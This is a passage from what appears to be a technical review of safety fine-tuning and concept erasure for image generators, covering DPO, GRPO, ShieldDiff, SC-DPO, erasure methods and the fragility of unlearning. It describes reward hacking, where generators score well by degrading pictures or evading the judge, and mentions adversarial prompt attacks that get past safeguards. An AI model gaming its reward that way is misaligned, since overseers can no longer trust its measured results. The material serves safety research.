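| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor for flagged pictures | Explicit pictures | Swimwear pictures |
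|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 0.37 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 1.2% | 0.0005% |

Weakening the penalty from 1 to 0.2 removes most of the remaining explicit pictures, but swimwear nearly disappears too. Weakening it further to 0.1 removes almost no more, because the judge misses nearly all the explicit pictures that remain. These missed pictures become slightly more common, rising from 1% to 1.2% of all pictures, because they take up some of the probability that flagged pictures lost. No value of $\beta$ can get the explicit share below 1% with this judge.

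Real training is harder than in this example, which assumes that the generator can change the probability of one picture without affecting others. All of a generator's pictures depend on the same weights, so making one less likely can also change the probability of others.

### Learning from pairs

A judge often finds it easier to choose between two pictures than to give each a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers developed for language models, trains on such choices without a separate reward model. It assumes that the judge prefers $x^+$ to $x^-$ with probability $\sigma\bigl(r(x^+,c)-r(x^-,c)\bigr)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Rearranging the formula for $p^*$ gives the reward in terms of the two models:

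$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_0(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The two pictures in a pair have the same prompt, so $Z(c)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting $p_\theta$ in place of $p^*$ gives a loss that the developer can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_0(x^+\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_0(x^-\mid c)}\right)$$

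An autoregressive model can compute these probabilities exactly by multiplying its token probabilities. But according to *VCE* (2025), which presents a method for safe autoregressive generation, applying DPO directly to this task can make fine-tuning unstable.

For a diffusion model, the probability of a finished picture is too hard to compute. Diffusion-DPO replaces it with the error in predicting noise. The developer adds noise $\epsilon$ to a picture and measures $D_\theta(x)=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\rVert^2$ for the model in training and $D_0(x)$ for the original. In the form that *AlignGuard* (2024) gives, the loss is

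$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl[\bigl(D_\theta(x^+)-D_0(x^+)\bigr)-\bigl(D_\theta(x^-)-D_0(x^-)\bigr)\bigr]\Bigr)$$

Minimising this loss makes the model better than the original at denoising the preferred picture and worse at denoising the rejected one. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) outlines the derivation, which depends on an approximation, so $\beta$ here is not on quite the same scale as in the exact objective.

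The loss depends only on the difference between the change in error on the preferred picture and the change in error on the rejected one. If the error rises by 1 on the preferred picture and by 3 on the rejected one, the loss is the same as if the error had fallen by 1 on the preferred picture and risen by 1 on the rejected one. In the first case, however, the model has become worse at drawing both, so developers should track the error on preferred pictures separately.

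A safety classifier usually passes or fails each picture separately instead of comparing two. The developer can pair a picture that passed with one that failed for the same prompt, but some prompts won't produce both kinds. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes an alternative that learns from a yes-or-no label on each picture, with a loss similar to the one used in logistic regression.

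### Reinforcement learning over the denoising steps

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act and rewarding the outcome. DDPO, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this to diffusion by treating each denoising step as an action. The model's situation at a step is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$, and its action is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The judge scores only the finished picture, $x_0$. The developer then changes the weights in the direction

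$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0,c)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of steps. With a positive reward, this makes every step that led to the picture more likely, and with a negative reward, less likely. Each step adds random noise of known size, so its probability follows a simple bell curve that the developer can compute. The reward can come from any judge, even one whose gradients are unavailable, because training only needs the score.

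Recent work mostly uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares pictures from the same prompt. The generator draws $K$ pictures, and each reward $r_k$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_k=\frac{r_k-\bar r}{s+\delta}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes pictures with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and it limits the size of each update. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) notes that GRPO, unlike earlier methods, needs no extra network to estimate the expected reward.

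Many newer generators sample deterministically, so the starting noise determines every later step and leaves no alternatives to explore. *From Competition to Synergy* (2025) explains that Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO solved this by adding controlled randomness to the sampler during training.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of pictures that all get the same reward. Suppose each picture generated from a prompt has a 0.5% chance of being harmful, the generator draws 16 pictures, and the judge labels each one only as harmful or harmless. The chance that any of the 16 is harmful is only about 8%, so most groups provide no information about safety. This is probably one reason researchers train on prompts that provoke harmful pictures, even though developers also want to correct harm that appears unprompted.

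*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) keeps the generator's weights frozen and uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that sets how strongly to steer at each step.

### Fixed pairs and fresh pictures

Diffusion-DPO trains on a fixed set of image pairs. The developer can reuse the set many times without generating new images, but it won't include what the model has started to draw during training. If the model stops drawing photographic nudes and begins drawing painted ones, a set of photographs can't correct that. Training becomes a feedback loop only when the developer samples from the updated model and has those pictures judged.

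Reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO and GRPO generate new images throughout training. Training on preference pairs can also use new images if the developer collects new pairs each round, as Yang and colleagues did with D3PO, their version of DPO for diffusion models. D3PO applies the preference loss to one denoising step at a time, because storing the gradients for a whole sequence of steps would take more than 100 GB of GPU memory.

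Kumar, Deria and colleagues, who trained a model described below on fresh images, argue that fixed data can't keep up with harmful content that emerges during training. This is reasonable, but published comparisons don't isolate the effect of using fresh images. In *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026), the fixed-pair baseline uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 while their own model uses version 1.4, and the training prompts also differ.

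### D3PO and ShieldDiff

For D3PO's safety experiment, Yang and colleagues used 14 suggestive prompts, such as "provocative art" and "ambiguous beauty", which could produce either acceptable or explicit images. In each of ten rounds, they generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, in sets of seven that started from the same noise. One person marked the unsafe images and another checked the labels. The researchers show the safety rate only as a graph and say that the final model consistently produced safe images. They report no tests on other prompts and no measure of image quality for this experiment, so the result shows that human labels can correct a model's output on a few known prompts, but not how far the correction extends to others.

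The team also made each newly trained model the reference for the next round. This means the penalty limits how far the model moves in a single round but not how far it moves overall. If every round used the same reward and reached its optimum, the model's distribution after $n$ rounds would be proportional to $p_0\exp(nr/\beta)$. In the holiday example, ten such rounds at $\beta=1$ would produce the table's last row, with almost no swimwear left. A developer who resets the reference should also measure each model's distance from the original.

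Han, Mohamed and Li (2024), in *ShieldDiff*, used DDPO to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their reward combined a penalty from the nudity detector NudeNet, which depended on the body parts it found, with a CLIP score for how well the picture matched its prompt. They tested the fine-tuned model on the sexual prompts from Schramowski and colleagues' risky set and on two other collections, and NudeNet found no nudity in about 98% of the pictures from each. They don't give the original model's rate on this measure, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

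On 30,000 captions of everyday scenes, ShieldDiff's FID worsened from 19.6 to 24.6. Its score for matching the captions hardly changed (26.4 to 26.3), and a model that predicts aesthetic ratings scored the pictures slightly higher than before. ESD, a concept-erasure method, removed more of the nudity from pictures made with the risky prompts (99.1%) and had a better FID (21.2), but its pictures matched the captions less well (25.1).

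That 98% is weak evidence because NudeNet was used both to train the model and to test it. Han and colleagues also attacked the model with SneakyPrompt, a program that searches for prompts that get past safeguards, and NudeNet flagged 3.3% of the resulting pictures. They inspected the flagged pictures and judged them all to be false alarms. But this inspection can't reveal nudity that NudeNet missed, and using NudeNet as a reward would encourage the model to produce such pictures.

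### SafetyDPO and a separate cost for harm

AlignGuard, originally called SafetyDPO, applies Diffusion-DPO to safety. For each harmful concept, a language model writes prompts that would produce it, then writes a safe version of each that changes as little else as possible. Pictures from the harmful prompts are labelled as rejected and pictures from the safe ones as preferred. This makes it easy to collect pairs for many kinds of harm, but if nobody checks the pictures, some pairs will be wrong, as OpenAI found when it labelled pictures by their prompts. According to the survey *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), DUO also treats safety as a preference problem. DUO did well on nudity in Na and colleagues' comparison.

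Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that training only on safety lowers quality. Their method, SC-DPO, ranks pictures by a combined reward:

$$R_\lambda(x,c)=R(x,c)-\lambda\,C(x)$$

$R$ comes from PickScore, an existing model that predicts which pictures people prefer. $C$, the harm cost, comes from a separate model that the team trained on GPT-4o's judgements of about 80,000 pairs of pictures. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against quality. In each pair, the picture with the higher combined reward becomes the preferred one.

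The training set has 7,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 3,000 for harmless ones. SDXL, a larger generator, generated an image for each harmful prompt. GPT-4 then rewrote the prompt in milder terms, and SDXL edited the image to match. The two images therefore differ mainly in the harmful part, so the model is less likely to learn something irrelevant, such as a change of background. The pairs are fixed, and their images come from SDXL rather than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model being trained.

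Ruan and colleagues tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. ImageReward in the table is another model of human preference.

| Measure | Original | SafetyDPO | SC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pictures, risky sexual prompts | 31.9% | 10.5% | 4.4% |
| Flagged pictures, a second set of sexual prompts | 57.1% | 19.8% | 13.7% |
| ImageReward, safe prompts | 0.161 | −0.106 | 0.282 |
| Match with everyday captions | 26.6 | 25.7 | 26.6 |
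| FID, everyday captions | not given | 22.3 | 19.4 |

These results come from a competitor of SafetyDPO, and SC-DPO's higher ImageReward score comes partly from training on human preferences. Still, the table supports the team's main argument, because SC-DPO reduced harm further without the same loss of quality.

Across all seven categories of risky prompts, SC-DPO reduced the share of pictures that were flagged from 35.5% to 17.1%. The share fell from 54.1% to 14.6% for sexual content and from 21.7% to 9.5% for hateful content, but rose from 10.2% to 19.8% for illegal activity. Ruan and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few examples of illegal activity. Developers should check every category after fine-tuning, including those the training wasn't meant to change.

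Attacks also remained effective. Under MMA, a method for generating adversarial prompts, 30.2% of SC-DPO's pictures were still inappropriate.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

In one of the most detailed recent experiments with fresh samples, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with GRPO. They trained on more than 1,900 nudity prompts and over 7,100 harmless ones about the number, colour and position of objects. The reward came from HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences, which measures how well a picture's embedding matches its prompt's. They did not use a classifier to judge whether the training pictures were safe.

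Rewarding a good match would normally encourage nudity on a nudity prompt. The team therefore averaged the embeddings of some safe descriptions and of some unsafe ones, and used the difference as a safety direction. If a prompt's embedding leans towards the unsafe side, the reward uses a version of it that has moved half a unit in the safe direction:

$$z'=\frac{z+0.5\,v}{\lVert z+0.5\,v\rVert}$$

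Here $z$ is the prompt's embedding and $v$ is the safety direction, both of length 1. The reward is high when the generated image shows what a safer version of the prompt would describe.

On the risky prompts, Q16 flagged 48.9% of the original model's pictures and 18.1% of the new model's. NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 646 to 31. Neither classifier supplied the reward, so this is better evidence than ShieldDiff's. The reduction also covered hate, violence and self-harm, even though the harmful training prompts were all about nudity, and the team sees this as generalisation. But Qu and colleagues found that Q16 makes many mistakes, and some of the drop may come from a general change in style that Q16 scores as harmless. Human ratings of the pictures would help settle this.

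The effect on quality was mixed. On GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right places, the score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. Some of that gain may come from the harmless training prompts, which resembled the test, but the score also rose to 44.1% when the team trained on nudity prompts alone. On 3,000 everyday captions, the FID worsened from 37.4 to 52.3. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures and say the change reflects a shift in the kind of picture more than a loss of quality. Even so, a shift of that size is a drawback for a developer who wants harmless pictures to stay as they were.

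The paper's abstract reports a reduction to 18.07% inappropriate pictures and 15 nudity detections, but no single model achieved both results. The model with 15 detections was a variant trained with unsafe descriptions only, and Q16 flagged 33.4% of its pictures.

### Reward hacking

A generator can raise its measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure, a problem called reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to rewards that capture only part of what people want, such as aesthetic appeal or a match with the prompt. According to *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), the usual sign is that the score keeps rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

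A generator trained with a safety reward can score well by leaving out content, whether or not it is harmful. When Han and colleagues rewarded ShieldDiff only for avoiding nudity, its pictures lost quality and matched their prompts less closely. SalUn, an unlearning method they used as a baseline, is an extreme case. It scored 100% on removing nudity from pictures generated from risky prompts, but it often drew a random clothed person whatever the prompt asked for.

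Kumar and colleagues measured the effect by training the same generator with different rewards. The unsafe score in the table is NudeNet's average on nudity prompts. Lower unsafe scores and higher match scores are better.

| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 90.9 | 27.1 |
| Match harmless prompts, avoid harmful ones | 0.246 | 99.6 | 28.8 |
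| The same, plus a penalty from LLaVA | 0.151 | 103.4 | 28.4 |
| Avoid harmful prompts only | 0.018 | 167.5 | 23.3 |
| Match a safer version of harmful prompts | 0.002 | 98.5 | 28.7 |

In the fourth row, the reward was the negative of the match between the picture and a harmful prompt. A ruined picture matches a harmful prompt poorly, so it also earns a high reward. The unsafe score fell by 98%, but the FID nearly doubled, and a check for nudity alone would have missed that damage. The last reward did better because it gave the generator something acceptable to draw instead.

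Collapsed pictures are easy to notice, but the generator may instead learn to produce harmful pictures that the judge misses, as can also happen with guidance. The table can't show this because NudeNet supplied the scores. People would have to check the unflagged pictures.

### Remedies and their costs

A stronger penalty keeps the generator closer to the original, which helps to prevent collapse but also preserves more of the harm. In the holiday example, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 brings back many of the swimwear pictures but increases the explicit share from 1.3% to 4.9%. The penalty also can't correct the judge's mistakes. Its form may matter too. Most developers use the KL divergence by default, and *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) examines how alternatives affect the training of autoregressive models.

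Developers can also reduce the weight of safety within the reward. Ruan and colleagues tried three values of this weight, $\lambda$. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 reduced the flagged share from 26.0% to 22.1% and barely changed how well pictures matched everyday captions (scores of 26.54 and 26.46). Raising it to 0.25 reduced the flagged share only to 21.5%, and the match score fell to 25.97. The middle setting was the best of the three. SC-DPO's main result at that setting was lower, at 17.1%, so the two tests probably used different prompts.

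Combining several judges makes it harder for the generator to get a high reward by exploiting one judge's weakness. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, adding LLaVA reduced the unsafe score from 0.246 to 0.151, but the FID and the match with the prompt got slightly worse. Training is also slower because a large judge has to examine every picture, and harmful pictures that all the judges miss still receive a full reward. If the scores are added together, a high enough score for attractiveness can offset some harm. For the most serious categories, a developer should therefore reject a picture outright, whatever its other scores.

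Early stopping means ending the training before the pictures deteriorate. It takes little effort, but to know when to stop, the developer needs a measure that the training hasn't used, because the reward will still be rising when the pictures start to get worse. Stopping early also leaves some harm that longer training would have removed. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* adds that early stopping avoids the deterioration without fixing its cause, so the same weakness remains when training resumes.

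Updating the judge during training deals with the cause more directly. *The Image as Its Own Reward* proposes an adversarial version, in which the reward comes from comparing the generator's pictures with reference images. This could help keep pictures realistic, but realistic pictures can still be harmful. For safety, the developer would also need to have people label the new model's pictures, especially those the judge passed, and retrain the judge on those labels before the next round.

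## Removing a concept with the model's own predictions

Most of the fine-tuning methods above need a judge to score or rank training pictures. Concept erasure, which changes a model's weights so that it no longer produces a certain kind of content, can work without a judge. The developer only has to name the concept. A diffusion model already predicts different noise when its prompt mentions nudity, for example, and the developer can use that difference to work out how to change the model.

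### The target in Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which ShieldDiff's tests used as a baseline. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates image $x$, and $p_0(c\mid x)$ the model's implied probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$. The aim is a model that generates images of $c$ less often:

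$$p_\theta(x)\propto\frac{p_0(x)}{p_0(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. For example, if the original model generates two images equally often, but the first has a 90% probability of showing nudity and the second has 10%, then at $\eta=1$ the edited model should generate the first one-ninth as often as the second.

By Bayes' rule, $p_0(c\mid x)$ is proportional to $p_0(x\mid c)/p_0(x)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

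$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)=\nabla_x\log p_0(x)-\eta\bigl[\nabla_x\log p_0(x\mid c)-\nabla_x\log p_0(x)\bigr]$$

Scores and noise predictions differ only by a factor, so the noise that the edited model should predict is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_0(x_t)-\eta\bigl[\epsilon_0(x_t,c)-\epsilon_0(x_t)\bigr]$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the original model's prediction. The bracket is the guidance towards the concept, and the minus sign reverses it. If the original predicts 0.2 for some value without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "nudity", the target at $\eta=1$ is −0.1. Safe latent diffusion makes a similar adjustment every time it draws a picture, while ESD trains it into the weights.

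Training uses a frozen copy of the original model and a copy to edit:

1. The edited copy starts from noise and partly draws a picture of the concept.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in this unfinished picture twice, once with the concept as the prompt and once without a prompt.
3. The developer combines the two predictions into the target.
4. A training step moves the edited copy's prediction for the concept closer to the target.

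Gandikota and colleagues repeated this step 1,000 times without photographs or labels. ESD does not include a judge, so it becomes part of a feedback loop only when a developer erases a concept because a judge flagged it, then samples from the model again.

The developer also has to choose which weights to edit. To erase an artist's style, Gandikota and colleagues edited the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture, because a style usually appears only when the prompt names the artist. For nudity they edited the other layers, because nudity can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the 4,703 risky prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures in which NudeNet found exposed body parts, and the edited model produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered its training data, produced 417.

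### Concept ablation and safe self-distillation

In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023), Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues used a different target, the model's own prediction for a broader "anchor" concept. To erase Grumpy Cat, a cat famous online, they trained the model to respond to "Grumpy Cat" as it would to "cat". An extra term in the loss keeps training the model on ordinary cats so that it can still generate them. The method takes about five minutes per concept.

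Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that it's less obvious what should replace nudity or violence. Their method, safe self-distillation, uses the model's prediction without any prompt as the target. ESD with $\eta=0$ has the same target, but takes the prediction from a frozen copy instead of the model in training. A second copy, whose weights are a slowly updated average of the trained model's, generates the training pictures and becomes the final model. The averaging helps because the trained model loses the concept early but soon starts to generate worse pictures in general.

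Kim and colleagues tested erasure with Schramowski and colleagues' country prompts. NudeNet found nudity in 74.2% of the original model's pictures and 1.7% after safe self-distillation. ESD reduced the rate to 14.3% when it edited the cross-attention layers and 43.3% when it edited the others, although Gandikota and colleagues recommend editing the others for nudity. Editing the cross-attention layers may have worked better here because they handle the prompt, and every prompt contained the word "body".

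Erasing many concepts at once was harder. When Kim and colleagues removed 20 harmful concepts together, nudity on the same prompts fell only to 12.6% with their method and 47.4% with ESD. They argue that pushes away from several concepts can cancel each other out.

### How the codebook method works

*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* adds the judge that ESD lacks. A unified autoregressive model both draws the pictures and judges them, and the developer edits its codebook. A round works as follows:

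1. The developer supplies prompts that share one kind of harm, such as violence, and the model draws a picture for each.
2. The same model examines the pictures and picks out the harmful ones.
3. For each prompt that led to a harmful picture, the model writes a safer version. Templates tell it to replace the unsafe words and change little else. It then draws the safer version.
4. The developer compares the codebook vectors behind the harmful and safe pictures, finds the directions that separate them, and removes those directions from the codebook.
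5. The developer fine-tunes the codebook on safe pictures to restore quality, without using the removed directions.

Step 3 suits prompts that contain something unsafe. The paper gives "A painting of a gorgeous woman" as an example of the problem, but every word in that prompt is harmless, and the paper doesn't explain what the model should replace.

The comparison in step 4 works on matrices. Each picture uses $K$ tokens, and each token's codebook vector has $D$ numbers, so a picture corresponds to a table of $K$ rows and $D$ columns. With $F_i^u$ for the unsafe picture in pair $i$ and $F_i^s$ for the safe one, the average difference over $n$ pairs is

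$$E=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(F_i^u-F_i^s\bigr)$$

Averaging should cancel differences unrelated to harm, such as a change of background. But each position is averaged separately, so blood that appears in a different corner of each picture may partly cancel too.

Singular value decomposition then writes $E$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are directions at right angles to each other, in order of how much of the average difference lies along them. The method treats the first $k$ as harmful, and $k=8$ gave the best balance between safety and quality. With those columns in a matrix $V_k$, and one codebook vector in each row of $W$, the removal is

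$$P=V_kV_k^\top,\qquad W_{\text{proj}}=W(I-P)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. If a codebook vector were (3, 4) and the harmful direction were the first axis, the vector would become (0, 4). For several kinds of harm, the method puts their directions together in one matrix. Directions from different harms may not be at right angles, and a developer would have to correct for that before using this formula.

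The fine-tuning in step 5 learns a change $\Delta$ to the codebook. To keep it away from the harmful directions, the method takes the columns of $V$ along which the average difference is close to zero, puts them in a matrix $V_{\text{null}}$, and uses

$$Q=V_{\text{null}}V_{\text{null}}^\top,\qquad W_{\text{safe}}=W_{\text{proj}}+\Delta Q$$

Since $QP=0$, fine-tuning cannot restore what the projection removed. However, this guarantee covers only the $k$ directions in $V_k$, so any harm along other directions remains.

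### Five rounds compared with one removal

The team ran the method on four kinds of harm, with 100 pairs in the first round and 100 more in each later round. The table shows the percentage of pictures that NudeNet (for sexual content) or Q16 (for the rest) flagged. The last column shows the results of a single removal that used 300 pairs.

| Harm | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | One removal, 300 pairs |
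|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12.8 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Violence | 39.8 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 20.5 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 23.5 |
| Self-harm | 40.2 | 30.9 | 24.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Shocking | 53.3 | 44.3 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 34.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first three rounds. After that, a fifth of the pictures from violent prompts and a third of those from shocking prompts were still flagged, and 200 more pairs made no real difference. Some of the flagged pictures may be Q16's false alarms. Others may show harm that the model doesn't detect, or harm that a few directions can't capture.

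It's less clear that repetition helped. Each round added data, so only the last column separates the effect of more rounds from that of more pairs. In all four categories, three rounds did better than one removal with the same number of pairs, by 0.7 to 3 percentage points. The paper gives no error bars. If the team generated one image for each of the 4,703 risky prompts, a category has about 670 images on average, and the difference between two such results has a standard error of about 1 point for sexual content and 2 to 3 points for the others. No single gap is convincing, but all four favour repetition, which is some evidence that it helped.

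The paper is also somewhat unclear about what happens between rounds. According to the text, the whole cycle repeats, but the printed algorithm takes the pairs as given and starts every projection from the original codebook. Running that algorithm for three rounds would produce the same codebook as one removal with all 300 pairs. The team presumably generated new pictures from the updated model each round, and a developer would need to do the same to get a real feedback loop.

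Removal damaged the pictures, and fine-tuning repaired most of the damage. On everyday captions, the score for matching the caption fell from 30.5 to 26.1 after the projection and recovered to 30.2 after fine-tuning. The FID rose slightly, from 68.8 to 70.7; these values are high because the team used only 1,000 images. The score on GenEval, the test of objects and their positions, fell from 0.64 to 0.62. The team also tried fine-tuning the codebook directly on harmful prompts paired with safe pictures, but that reduced flagged sexual content only to 10.6% and worsened the FID to 79.0.

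The method also cut the share of pictures flagged as sexual from 9–14% to 3–6% on six models. Editing a codebook only with prompts about violence also reduced the share of flagged pictures for related prompts, from 61% to 47% for blood and from 45% to 32% for weapons.

### Whether the model can judge itself

The paper describes the method as self-improving, without additional external feedback. The labels need no such feedback, but the developer still supplies prompts sorted by kind of harm and templates for the rewriting. The model doesn't evaluate any kind of harm that the developer leaves out.

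A model also can't flag what it doesn't recognise. The team compared the self-judge and existing detectors with human judgements of 500 pictures. The table shows what share of the human-labelled harmful pictures each found, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

| Harm | Found by self-judge | Found by detector | Kappa, self-judge | Kappa, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 88% | 76% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
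| Violence | 84% | 72% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Self-harm | 90% | 86% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Shocking | 81% | 79% | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The self-judge did better than the detectors but still missed 10% to 19% of the harmful pictures. An isolated miss does little damage, because removing a direction also affects pictures that the judge never flagged. But if the model consistently fails to recognise some kind of harm, that kind contributes nothing to the average difference in any round, so repeating the cycle won't help.

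Human labels worked better than the model's own for subtler harms. On one test set, the share of harmful pictures for hate speech fell from 17% to 12% with the model's labels and to 10% with human ones. For fraud, it fell from 22% to 17% with the model's labels and to 14% with human ones. For pornography, it fell from 37% to 19% with either kind. *Safeguard Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Human Feedback Inversion* (2024) uses human feedback earlier, to learn a token that stands for the unwanted concept, and then removes whatever the token represents by safe self-distillation.

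The codebook results are stronger evidence than ShieldDiff's because NudeNet and Q16, which scored the final pictures, hadn't supplied the labels. But the detectors in the table matched human judgments less closely than the self-judge did, and the paper reports no human rating of the final pictures.

The judge could also get worse from round to round. If a model uses the same codebook to read and draw pictures, removing the features of blood could make it worse at recognising blood. The team found almost no change in general image understanding (29.1 to 29.0 on the MMMU benchmark), but reported no figures for how well the edited model recognises harm. A developer can avoid this risk by keeping the original model as the judge.

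### Damage to harmless content

Stronger erasure does more damage to the model's pictures of other things. Gandikota and colleagues erased nudity at three strengths and measured how much less often a classifier recognised ordinary objects in the edited model's pictures.

| Erasure strength $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

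Going from the weakest setting to the strongest removed about half of the remaining nudity and did nearly five times as much damage.

They also erased ten kinds of object, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%, but its accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing the French horn reduced accuracy on the others to 49.4%, although they included churches, chainsaws and garbage trucks, which have little to do with horns. Erasing churches mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of the pictures.

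The risk of damage is higher for content that resembles the erased concept. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by editing layers outside cross-attention, other artists' styles lost some of their features. Kumari and colleagues report that concept ablation hardly affects nearby concepts, such as other breeds of cat, but *All but One* (2023), which proposes a competing method, describes the effect as leaking to nearby concepts.

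The usual quality tests can't show whether a model with nudity erased still produces closely related harmless images, such as classical paintings and medical illustrations. ESD's FID on everyday captions improved from 14.5 to 13.7 at the weakest setting, but Gandikota and colleagues note that those captions come from a dataset without nudity. The codebook paper has the same limitation. A developer should write a separate set of harmless prompts close to the erased concept and have people compare the pictures from before and after the erasure.

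A newer method tries to avoid causing the damage. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) uses the original model to measure how much information about the concept remains in the edited model's pictures, and trains the edited model to reduce it. It also keeps the edited model's overall range of pictures close to what the original generates without a prompt. The paper reports good erasure without a separate repair step on a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects. Harmful content may be harder to erase because its boundaries are less clear.

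### Whether erased content is gone

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on ordinary images, as a developer might do to improve them. Erased content often came back, which contradicts the earlier claim by Gandikota and colleagues that a user can't circumvent ESD even with access to the weights.

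In the clearest case, the team erased 100 celebrities from the model and then fine-tuned it on pictures of other celebrities. When they used ESD for the erasure, a face classifier recognised the erased people in 14% of generated pictures before fine-tuning and 95% after it. The model can't have learned those faces from the fine-tuning pictures, which showed only other people. ESD had made the faces harder to generate, but the information was still in the weights.

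The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that usually produce inappropriate images. The unsafe content was violence, hate, harassment and self-harm, and Q16 scored the images.

| Method | Unsafe content, before | Unsafe content, after | Celebrities, before | Celebrities, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 55% | 84% | 14% | 95% |
| EraseDiff | 32% | 88% | 0% | 69% |
| SHS | 40% | 85% | 8% | 89% |
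| SalUn | 84% | 87% | 36% | 94% |
| MACE | 28% | 32% | 4% | 39% |
| UCE | 65% | 67% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Safe self-distillation | not given | not given | 56% | 97% |

UCE, which calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them, hardly changed after the fine-tuning. That is impressive for celebrities, but 65% of its pictures from the unsafe prompts were already flagged before the fine-tuning, so there was less erased content to bring back. MACE combines a formula with training and gave the best result on unsafe content. Safe self-distillation has no figures for unsafe content because erasing it left the model unable to draw anything properly. Kim and colleagues erased 20 harmful concepts without this problem, so the outcome may depend heavily on the settings.

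Erased objects also appeared when nobody had asked for them. After fine-tuning, a model that had lost the ability to draw cars sometimes drew one when prompted for an aeroplane. If violence or nudity returned in this way, users with harmless prompts would see it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the return with a simplified linear model. Erasure removes certain directions from the weights, and fine-tuning moves the weights along directions of its own. If the two sets overlap, the fine-tuning pushes the weights back along the erased directions. The size of that push, $G$, satisfies

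$$G\ge 2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)\,\gamma}$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the picture at step $t$, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest overlap between any fine-tuning direction and the erased ones. The team concludes that any overlap at all brings some of the concept back. The formula supports a weaker claim, because $\gamma$ is zero if even one fine-tuning direction avoids the erased ones, and then it guarantees nothing. The team also acknowledges that real generators aren't linear, and that its tests used academic benchmarks, not deployed products.

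The codebook paper reports no test of later fine-tuning. It did test prompts from three collections that researchers built to attack diffusion models, and the rate of flagged nudity fell from 25% to 3%, from 20% to 5% and from 14% to 2%. Those attacks weren't designed for the edited codebook, so attacks that target it directly might succeed more often.

### Making erasure last

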